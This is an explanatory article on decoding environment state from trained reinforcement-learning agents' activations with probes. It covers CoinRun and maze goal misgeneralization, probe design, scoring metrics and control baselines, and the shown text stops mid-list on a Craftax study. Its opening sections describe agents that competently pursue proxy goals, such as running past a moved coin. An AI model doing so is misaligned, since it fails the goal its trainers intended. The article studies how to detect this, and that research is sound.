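# Decoding environment state from the activations of trained reinforcement learning agents

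## Why read an agent's activations before saying what it wants?

In reinforcement learning, a neural network receives an observation, such as a video game frame, and chooses an action. The environment occasionally gives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the choices that led to it more likely. A network trained this way is called an agent. Many agents behave as though they had goals, which can lead observers to infer a goal from behaviour alone.

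Decoding environment state can help check part of a claim about what an agent wants. Researchers record the network's activations, the numbers it computes between observation and action, and try to read facts about the environment from them, such as where the cheese is in a maze, which way a box will move, or whether a king is in danger. An agent that steers by the cheese must have some information about where it is. But if an agent walks past the cheese, its behavior doesn't show whether it has that information.

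### An agent that runs past its coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 such levels, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible spot, the agent still navigated the level competently but generally ran past the coin to the end.

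The raw success rate is weak evidence of the agent's goal here, because any agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A script that switched at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 per cent, and Armstrong and colleagues think the gap plausibly reflects the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent jumping endlessly on the spot at the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it.

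The evidence on whether the coin has any effect is slightly mixed. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they calculated a player would if it could not see the coin. But when Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and actually made the coin invisible, their agent earned nearly the same reward over 1,000 episodes. If the coin affects these agents at all, the effect is weak. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels also greatly improved the original agent's behaviour.

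Langosco and colleagues built three more demonstrations. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it kept heading for that corner after they moved the cheese. Other researchers later studied this agent's internals. A second maze agent, rewarded in training for reaching a yellow diagonal line, had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem in testing, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In the last game, the agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

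### Goal misgeneralization is a claim about behaviour

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or flails.

Langosco and colleagues formalize the distinction by comparing two accounts of a recorded trajectory τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of the trajectory averaged over goals an agent might be pursuing, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over fixed rules that map observations to actions without a goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. They checked the definition on constructed walks through a gridworld. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a walk to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a walk that turned random after an unfamiliar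 start.

That calculation uses only observations and moves, not activations. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it could do so after a little tuning. But they say their definition does not require an internal representation of a goal. So we can correctly conclude that an agent's goal misgeneralized without knowing what the agent registered about the coin.

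*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives a theoretical explanation of why training permits this failure, also without examining the agent's activations. It calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal there can substantially reduce the return on the true goal. Suppose a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing and returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α on average. Training only finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, so if α ≤ ε, the proxy-pursuing policy counts as good enough. The paper's remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's return is furthest below the best achievable. In its gridworld experiments, this made the failure rarer but did not always eliminate it.

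More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours, some in one stage and some in two, and then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairings. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, so the preferences are fairly coherent even where training never constrained them. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem suggested, so it would be unwise to treat either preference as fixed in such networks.

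### Four explanations for one run

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example and says the agent "ignored the coin". "Ignored" can describe several quite different situations.

The agent may not have detected the coin. In training, the coin and end wall always appeared together, so a network could collect every coin without any internal signal that separates coins from scenery. Or the agent may have detected the coin, but coins may have no effect on its choice of actions. A nearby coin could also make the agent slightly more likely to move towards it, but have less influence than the right-hand end. Finally, the agent may have been unable to reach the coin. A skilled player could reach the test coins, but getting to one on a ledge behind the agent requires climbing and turning left, and an agent that has spent its training running right may be bad at both.

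The agent may keep jumping against the wall, with the coin behind it, for any of four reasons. It may carry no signal for the coin, it may carry one but not use it, it may be more attracted to the wall than to the coin, or it may never have learned to double back, whether or not it detects the coin. The agent would behave the same way in each case, so more footage of the same sort would not separate them. The invisible-coin test helps a little, because an agent strongly drawn to the coin should have earned more reward when the coin was visible. But the test cannot distinguish an agent that misses the coin from one that detects it and doesn't use that information.

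In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever its action probabilities looked uncertain. The agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. If the network's internal state carries no information about the coin, no alarm that relies on that state can detect that the coin has been moved.

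Information can also be detectable in a model's activations without the model using it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models prompted to navigate a small grid, a different kind of system from the agents above. In 34.2 to 58.3 per cent of the situations they examined, the model chose a worse move while a simple readout of its activations ranked the best move first. The opposite mismatch occurred in at most 1.8 per cent. This comparison needs some caution, because the researchers trained the readout on the right answers and nobody trained the models on them. Still, a bad choice is poor evidence that the information was missing.

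### What there is to read

An agent usually has two outputs. The policy is a set of probabilities over the available actions, which the agent uses to choose its next action. The value output predicts future reward. It doesn't directly affect which action the agent takes, but the training algorithm uses it to improve the policy.

Langosco and colleagues looked slightly past behaviour by examining an agent's value output. Across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the predicted reward was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value output peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The network's value and policy outputs had therefore learned different proxies, so neither can substitute for the other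 as evidence of what the agent wants.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes between the input and these outputs. Networks that take images usually begin with convolutional layers, in which small filters slide across the picture and each produces a grid of numbers. Each grid, called a channel, is a rough map of the picture. If a channel responded to coins, its values would be high where the coins are. Langosco and colleagues gave their agents one frame at a time and no memory. Other agents carry some activations, called the recurrent state, from one time step to the next, which lets them retain information about things no longer in view. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied one such agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and its recurrent state is a stack of grids that they expected to line up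 with the squares of the board.

Few activations have an obvious meaning, so researchers train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to interpret them. They run the agent, save its activations at some layer, and label each saved set with the fact of interest, such as whether a coin is on screen. The probe learns to predict the label from the activations while the agent stays frozen, and the researchers then score the probe on data not used in training. The method comes from the study of language, where *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes it as training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and left a rich catalogue of information that networks contain. It adds that researchers still need to think hard about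 what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

### Present, decodable, registered

Much confusion about probes comes from running together three claims, and the coin is a convenient way to pull them apart.

A fact is *present in the input* if it can be determined from the observation. When the coin is on screen, its position is in the pixels, whether or not the agent uses it. Trinh and colleagues showed that a network can use this information. They trained a separate helper network to decide from the raw image when the expert should take over. It called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was there and never when it was absent. For an agent without memory, a coin that has scrolled off the screen is no longer present in the input.

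Calling a fact *decodable* means only that a probe can predict it from the agent's activations, on unseen data, better than suitable baselines can. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses a similarly limited definition of recovering the state, which means that the state is "linearly recoverable from the policy's features, and nothing more".

The indirect evidence on whether the agent's activations encode the coin is mixed. Trinh and colleagues gave a second helper the agent's late activations instead of the image. It called the expert less often when the coin was there (6.1 per cent) than when it was not (13.4 per cent), and seemed to rely on ledges. They conclude that the agent's activations do not capture the coin. That may well be right, but the helper was rewarded for good results, not for reporting coins, and relying on ledges may have been good enough. *Understanding RL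 Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found a combination of channels that responds to coins in the middle layers of another CoinRun network, also trained with the coin at the end of the level. The coin could therefore be decodable from a network's middle layers but not from its late ones.

A fact is *registered* if the activations carry it in a form that the agent's later computation uses as information about that fact. Hilton and colleagues found a near example by accident. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, triggered the network's response to coins, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for one time step. This false coin signal fed into a later output. However, the example is a single frame, the rise did not change the agent's behaviour, and the network may have been responding partly to the wall.

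An agent can also register the coin without pursuing it. It may run past the coin because its policy doesn't respond to coins, because something else attracts it more, or because it cannot make the jump. Showing that the agent registered the coin would rule out only a fourth explanation, that it failed to register the coin at all.

### Why games and mazes

Nearly all of this research takes place in games and mazes, mainly because exact labels are easy to get there. Training a probe requires thousands of examples labeled with the true state of the environment, and the program that draws a CoinRun level has the coin's coordinates in memory at every step.

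Luo and colleagues could compute the value of each move on their grid from the shortest remaining path to the goal, given what the model had uncovered so far. No such calculation exists for their simulated web shop, so they had to estimate the value of each candidate click on a product by playing out 40 continuations from it.

Games also let an experimenter change one fact while holding the rest constant, as with the invisible coin and the permeable wall. They can also supply endless new levels, and training on more levels seems to make more of a network's features interpretable. When Hilton and colleagues trained networks on only 100 CoinRun levels, two researchers judged between 4 and 53 per cent of the features they inspected to be interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70 to 96 per cent. They acknowledge that these judgements were subjective, but the gap is large.

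Labels can be exact and still describe the environment in different terms from the ones a network uses. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, whose record of each square is often more naturally described as "mine" or "theirs" than as black or white. A probe trained on disc colours may therefore be a poor match for the network's own encoding, even though the game program supplies those colours without error.

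## How is a probe built, and how is its score read?

To build a probe, a researcher first picks a fact and writes a function that returns its value for any state of the environment. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) wrote or borrowed such functions for more than a hundred chess concepts and looked for those concepts in the neural network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. One function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others return scores from the code of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Stockfish's score for threats depends on which pieces are under attack and how heavily its programmers weighted each attack. If a probe predicts that score poorly, the network may lack information about the attacks, or it may weight them differently.

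Some labels depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can assign them only after the episode, a single play-through of a level, is over. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Bush and colleagues labelled every square of the Sokoban board UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT for the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or NEVER if no such push would follow. Once a box has left a square, that square's label switches to the direction of the next push from there, or to NEVER.

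### Where in the network to read

A probe's score for the same fact can be high in one layer and very low in another. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, networks that predict a game's next frames instead of playing it. Zhang scored the probes with r², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. In one model, the score for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout stayed between 0.84 and 0.85 through all the transformer layers. In the other, scores for the ball's position were as low as −1.45 in the early layers, while the score for its horizontal position reached 0.81 in the middle layers.

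It therefore makes sense to try every layer. McGrath and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, and some concepts peaked in an early layer and then faded, so a probe on the last layer alone would have missed them. But the best of 20 noisy scores is partly luck. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the layer on one set of held-out episodes and reporting its score on another, as Allchin did in the language-model experiments of *When Does Reward Teach State?*

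It also matters when the activations are read. Bush and colleagues' agent runs three rounds of internal computation before each move, and they read its recurrent state after the third. Some facts are missing from a single moment. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a still image without motion blur shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. They probed four released world models that encode one frame at a time. The probes recovered positions with an r² of about 0.94 to 0.98 but did no better than chance on velocities. A larger probe would not have helped, because the input did not contain the velocity.

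### Actor or critic

Many agents compute their policy and value outputs from mostly shared layers. Others use two separate networks, an actor for the policy and a critic for the value. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs on the Procgen games, using agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. They measured mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the activations of the separate networks differed from those of a shared one.

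| Information in the activations about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| future reward | +37% | +41% |
| which action the agent took between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| whether two sets of activations come from successive steps | −96% | +324% |

An imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts or rejects parts and earns reward for each correct decision, shows why an actor and a critic can encode different information. An ideal actor could reduce every observation to one of two codes, accept or reject. An ideal critic needs to encode how many parts are left, because that determines how much reward is still to come. It doesn't need to encode whether the current part is defective, so its code alone isn't enough to choose the right action.

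Whether the actor and critic share a network affects what a probe can show about an agent's goal. If they are separate and a probe finds the coin only in the critic, that doesn't show whether the actor, which chooses the actions, has information about the coin. In a shared network, the layers before the split serve both outputs, so a fact decoded there may affect only the value prediction. This is a real possibility in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues found that the value and policy outputs had learned different proxies. When there is a choice, the actor's activations are better for studying what an agent pursues.

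In the table, the separate actor carried 37 per cent more information about future reward than the shared network, although it was not trained to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data the agents collected. The critic's estimates influence how the policy changes during training, and they seem to push the agent towards situations where the observations themselves contain more information about future reward. The separate actor extracted about the same fraction of that information as the shared network did. So two agents' activations can contain different information just because the agents visit different situations.

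### Whose play supplies the data

On-policy data come from the agent's own play, so they cover the situations it normally encounters, but they can inflate a probe's score. Suppose a maze agent always takes the same corridor from the lower left to the upper right. Anything in its activations that tracks elapsed time will predict its position, even if the network has no other information about where it is.

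Allchin measured the size of this effect. The agents steer a small machine whose state changes with every symbol it receives. They see the symbols but never the state, and earn a reward if the machine ends in an accepting state. In one task, the state is the remainder when a binary number, fed in digit by digit, is divided by five. A probe trained and tested on the agents' own play achieved 0.48 of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. On random play, the figure was 0.26. Of 153 randomly generated machines, ten passed the threshold for recovering the state only on the agents' own play, and four passed only on random play. The agents visited at least 93 per cent of the states on average, so the problem was mostly that they visited them unevenly.

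Off-policy data come from behaviour other than the agent's own. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, collected 1,000 episodes with a random controller designed to cover a wide range of states. McGrath and colleagues used the same positions from human chess games at every stage of AlphaZero's training, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network and not from a change in the positions it was reaching.

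The drawback of off-policy data is that it can include situations the agent would never get into, where its activations may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. For a label like NEVER, which describes the agent's own future moves, random play would produce the wrong labels. It seems best to report both on-policy and off-policy scores where the probed fact allows it.

### Why whole episodes must stay together

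Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical. If a researcher splits the frames randomly into training and test sets, most test frames will closely resemble a training frame. A flexible enough probe can then score well by matching each test frame to the similar training frame and giving the same label. Researchers usually avoid this by assigning each episode entirely to either training or testing.

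Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they first split their data by frame, and discovered it when they split by episode instead. The frame split gave an r² of about 0.86 for velocity, which they attribute entirely to leakage between adjacent frames. Adjacent frames show almost the same positions and have almost the same velocity, so a probe can learn which velocity went with which scene.

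The leak is sometimes smaller. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models long sequences from random processes with hidden states, and probed for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. The median r² was 0.986 with a random split of positions within a sequence, and 0.976 on entirely new sequences. A random split can therefore be harmless, but confirming this requires testing on new sequences. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) splits individual observations at random for its position probe, and rightly notes that the score does not measure generalization to new episodes.

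McGrath and colleagues also split their data by position rather than by game, after removing exact duplicates. At least for concepts with continuous values, few test positions could have had a close neighbour in the training set, because the 160,000 positions used for training, validation and testing came from 100,000 games, or fewer than two per game on average.

Even splitting by episode is sometimes too lenient. Two episodes on the same maze have the same walls and perhaps the same cheese position. Garcin and colleagues' results show that activations can identify the level, so a probe could match them to a maze from training and output that maze's cheese position. Bush and colleagues avoided this by training their probes on 3,000 episodes from one set of levels and testing them on 1,000 episodes from another.

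### Fitting the probe

Most probes are weighted sums. Let z be the list of activations at one layer, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a constant. For a fact with a continuous value, such as a chess engine's score, the prediction is

g(z) = w·z + b

where w·z means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. McGrath and colleagues chose the w and b that minimize

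(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

over N training positions, where cₙ is the correct label for position n. The first part is the average squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, in which ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and λ sets how much they cost. The penalty drives weights that contribute little to exactly zero, so the probe ends up reading only some of the activations. Each AlphaZero layer has 16,384 activations. With that many free weights, a probe could fit accidental patterns in its 100,000 training positions. McGrath and colleagues tried three values of λ between 0.003 and 0.01 for each probe and kept the one that did best on validation positions.

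For a yes-or-no fact, they pass the sum through the logistic function:

g(z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. They minimized the same squared error and penalty as before. Logistic regression more commonly minimizes −[c log g + (1 − c) log(1 − g)], which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. When a fact has several classes, as in Sokoban, the probe has a separate list of weights for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum.

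The L1 penalty can make a probe miss information that is spread across the squares of the board. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active at the opponent's queen's square when that queen can be captured. The channel has 64 activations, one for each square, and queens are in danger on some squares much more often than on others. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the common squares and miss captures elsewhere, even though the network has all the information. Ridge regression, a common alternative, penalizes the squared weights. This shrinks the weights without setting many to zero, so it works better when information is spread thinly over many activations.

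These probes are deliberately weak, because a powerful one could compute the fact itself. As a result, they miss facts that the network encodes nonlinearly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by scrambling the true state of a simulated cart and pole with a reversible nonlinear function. A small neural network could still decode the state perfectly, but a linear probe did poorly. Similarly, in one late layer of the second model that Zhang studied, the r² for the ball was −0.27 with a linear probe and 0.91 with a small neural network. A low linear score therefore shows only that a weighted sum cannot recover the fact from that layer.

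### One square, a patch or the whole layer

In Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent, each layer's recurrent state has 32 channels laid out like the 8×8 board. A 1×1 probe predicts a square's label from the 32 activations at that square alone. With five classes, it has 160 weights. It uses the same weights at every square, so each board provides 64 training examples. A 3×3 probe also takes the activations at the eight neighbouring squares as input, and has 1,440 weights.

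A probe that read the whole layer would take 2,048 activations as input. It would need 655,360 weights to predict five classes for each of 64 squares, which would give it much more capacity to learn its own solution.

Comparing probe sizes helps locate the information. If the 3×3 probe is hardly better than the 1×1 probe, as Bush and colleagues found, the network probably stores most of its information about a square at that square's position. If the larger probe does much better, the information may lie in neighbouring positions, or the probe may be combining clues that the network itself has not combined. Whole-layer probes are useful for facts that belong to no particular square, such as which side is winning at chess. McGrath and colleagues read all 16,384 activations for every concept.

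### Predicting a direction

Angles need special treatment because 179° and −179° are only 2° apart in direction but 358 apart as numbers. A linear probe that could not distinguish them would predict their average, 0°, which points the opposite way.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) decoded the angle to a goal from a transformer they had trained to choose good moves in unfamiliar environments. They fitted one ridge regression to the sine of the angle and another to its cosine. Both change smoothly where the angle itself jumps from 180° to −180°. They then recovered the angle with arctan2(sine, cosine), which uses the signs of both numbers to find the right quadrant. For instance, if the probes predict a sine of 0.6 and a cosine of −0.6, the decoded angle is 135°. An ordinary arctangent of their ratio would give −45°, which is the opposite direction.

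The method always returns an angle, even when the probes detect almost nothing. Predictions of 0.01 and −0.01 also give 135°, but a tiny error in either could greatly change the angle, so the size of the predictions is worth checking too.

### What the score means

For continuous facts, researchers usually report r²:

r² = 1 − Σ(cₙ − g(zₙ))² / Σ(cₙ − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the average label in the test set. The fraction divides the probe's squared error by the squared error from always predicting c̄. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts c̄ scores 0. A negative score means that the probe did worse than the average, often because it fitted patterns in the training data that did not hold in the test set. Zhang got scores of about −0.5 after shuffling the labels so that they no longer matched the activations.

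The score also depends on how much the probed quantity varies. Suppose a probe for an agent's column in a maze has a mean squared error of 1. If the agent spends equal time in 20 columns, r² is 0.97. If it spends equal time in only four, the same error gives an r² of 0.2. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this ambiguity by reporting errors in physical units, and they also report them relative to the errors of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

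When a probe predicts classes, the obvious score is accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Accuracy can be very misleading when one class is much more common than the others. In Sokoban, for example, the agent never pushes a box off most squares. In a test set of 1,000 squares, 900 might be labelled NEVER and 25 with each of the four directions. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered NEVER would be right 90 per cent of the time.

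*Recovery*, the measure that Allchin uses, corrects for this:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where *majority* is the accuracy of always naming the commonest class. Always answering NEVER gives a recovery of 0. A probe with 96 per cent accuracy has a recovery of (0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.6, so it has made 60 per cent of the possible improvement. McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of yes and no cases for their yes-or-no concepts, which makes the majority 0.5. Their score, twice the accuracy minus one, is then the same as recovery.

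Bush and colleagues used macro F1 instead. For each class, precision is the fraction of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the class's true cases that the probe finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A probe that always answers NEVER has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.947. It scores 0 on each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is 0.947 / 5, or about 0.19. Balanced accuracy, which Allchin reports alongside recovery, is the average recall over the classes.

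The table compares four imaginary probes on these 1,000 squares. In the middle two rows, the probe predicts NEVER for every push it misses. In the last row, its false alarms are spread evenly over the four directions.

| Probe's answers | Accuracy | Recovery | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEVER for every square | 90% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Finds 15 of the 25 pushes in each direction | 96% | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
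| Finds all UP and DOWN pushes, 10 LEFT and no RIGHT | 96% | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Finds all 100 pushes, with 120 false alarms | 88% | −0.2 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The two probes with 96 per cent accuracy have the same recovery, although one never detects a push to the right. That probe has a lower macro F1, but only a separate score for each class would show which class it misses. The last probe detects every push but has a negative recovery, because its false alarms outnumber the mistakes of a probe that always predicts NEVER. Whether that makes it a bad probe depends on which matters more for the question, missed pushes or false alarms.

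McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no score marks the point at which a fact becomes present in the activations. Allchin counted the state as recovered when average recovery reached 0.5, and by that standard the agents failed on 106 of the 153 machines. They would have failed on 86 with a threshold of 0.3 and on 116 with a threshold of 0.7.

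## When is the fact in the agent and not only in the probe?

A probe can score well even if the agent has done nothing with the fact. Suppose a network's first layer copies the game image, and a researcher trains a large neural network on that layer to predict whether a coin is on screen. With enough examples, this probe will itself learn to recognize coins, even if the agent never separates coins from scenery. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

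### Layers cannot add information

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to make things worse. Let F be the fact, X the agent's input and Z the activations at some layer. The mutual information I(F; X) = H(F) − H(F | X) is the number of bits of uncertainty about F that knowing X removes. Because the network computes Z from X,

I(F; Z) ≤ I(F; X)

Processing an input X can lose information about a fact F but cannot create any. For an agent with memory, X has to include the earlier inputs. The inequality holds even if F is the agent's own next move, because the activations are still a function of X.

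If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about a fact as the inputs do. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this condition almost certainly holds for the language model BERT. Its activations would then contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, so there seems to be no point in probing them to measure how much they contain.

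The usual reply is that layers make information easier to extract. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but it is useless to a reader without the key. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore measure the information that a limited family of probes V, such as linear probes, can use:

I_V(Z → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | Z)

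H_V(F | Z) is the lowest average −log p(correct answer) that any probe in the family can achieve from Z. H_V(F) is the lowest average that any probe in the family can achieve without Z.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose a mouse and a piece of cheese are each equally likely to be in the left or right corridor, and the input has one number for each, 0 for left and 1 for right. The fact to decode is whether they are in the same corridor. The input determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than assign every case a probability of 50 per cent, because neither number helps without the other, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a later layer has a unit that outputs 1 when the two numbers match and 0 otherwise, a linear probe on that unit recovers the full bit.

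Ease of extraction also matters for the system being probed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also gave the scrambled state of their cart and pole to a world model, which a planner then used to choose actions. The planner solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three, although the input still contained the full state. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a network has made a fact easier to extract, which the following baselines try to measure.

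### The same probe on the raw input

An observation baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the agent's raw input. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the comparison gives no evidence that the network made the fact more accessible. McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many chess concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from its input. But the number of pieces each player had was easy to predict from the input and from every layer, both before and after training, so a high score for piece counts doesn't show anything about what AlphaZero learned.

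The baseline can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the network. McGrath and colleagues could predict the difference between the two players' piece counts only after the network was trained, although a linear probe that can read both counts should be able to subtract them. They attribute this to their sparsity penalty, which forces the probe to use only a small part of its input. Training seems to have concentrated the difference in fewer activations.

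Even when a probe on the activations clearly beats the observation baseline, training may not be the reason. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers and each layer has 16,384 activations, so a probe on the activations has more inputs. The activations are also nonlinear combinations of the input. In the corridor example, a linear probe could almost certainly tell whether the mouse and cheese were together from a few dozen nonlinear units with random weights.

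### The same probe on an untrained network

The untrained-network baseline trains the probe on activations from a network with the same design but random weights. If the probe does clearly better on the trained network, the design alone cannot explain the result. This baseline can be surprisingly strong, and some untrained networks contain units that respond to particular places. One set of random weights may be unusually good or bad, so it's best to try several.

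McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero at many stages of training. The r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps, and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, it was above 0.75 after ten layers. Only AlphaZero's weights differed between stages, so training must have caused the improvement.

That still doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the evaluation. Training might make a fact easier to decode as a side effect of learning something related. For example, if the cheese is always in a corner, a maze agent that learns to detect corners may also make the cheese's position easier to decode.

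### Shuffled and random labels

Another control keeps the activations but replaces the labels with meaningless ones. McGrath and colleagues gave each chess position a random number and trained probes to predict it. Since there is nothing to learn, the score on new positions should be about zero. This control shows how high a score the procedure can produce by chance, including by picking the best of 20 layers.

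A control that gives each frame its own random label does not detect leakage between adjacent frames, because neighbouring frames get unrelated labels. A better check gives every frame in an episode the same random label. If a probe can predict those labels on test frames, it must be recognizing episodes from the training set.

A control with random labels also cannot show whether the network computed a variable or only preserved it from the input. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a control probe on shuffled labels and reported decoding errors as a percentage of that probe's error. For cart-and-pole models, the error in decoding velocity was about 130 per cent when the model saw one video frame at a time and 10 to 11 per cent when it saw three. But the lowest errors, 0.7 to 2.3 per cent, came from models that received the true velocities as input and only had to preserve them.

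### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed a control for a probe's ability to memorize. They studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. They define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

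| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

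The large neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but far better at memorizing random ones. Its 97.3 per cent is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The last two rows show that accuracy can also understate what a layer has learned about grammar. The probe on ELMo's second layer barely beats the one on the untrained network on real tags, but it probably relies less on memorizing each word's usual tag, because individual words are harder to identify from that layer.

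An equivalent for a maze agent would be to give each square a permanent random colour and train a probe to predict the colour of the agent's square. If the same kind of probe predicts the agent's next move equally well, it may only have learned to identify the square and output the move the agent usually makes there.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, and treat a low value as inconclusive. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task rewards pure memorization, since a lookup table would solve it perfectly for every word in the training set. They see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorizing, because memorization is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a different problem, which is that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when a random language model replaced a trained one. The control task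 therefore measures the activations as well as the probe, and selectivity alone cannot separate the two.

### A tie in Craftax

A small study of an agent that plays Craftax shows why these baselines matter. Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters and a buffer of past observations. It trained for a billion steps, with rewards for completing achievements. Many achievements have prerequisites, such as collecting wood before making a pickaxe, so the researcher thought the agent might keep track of its current goal.

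The researcher trained linear probes to predict four candidates for that goal:

- the next achievement the agent would complete
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
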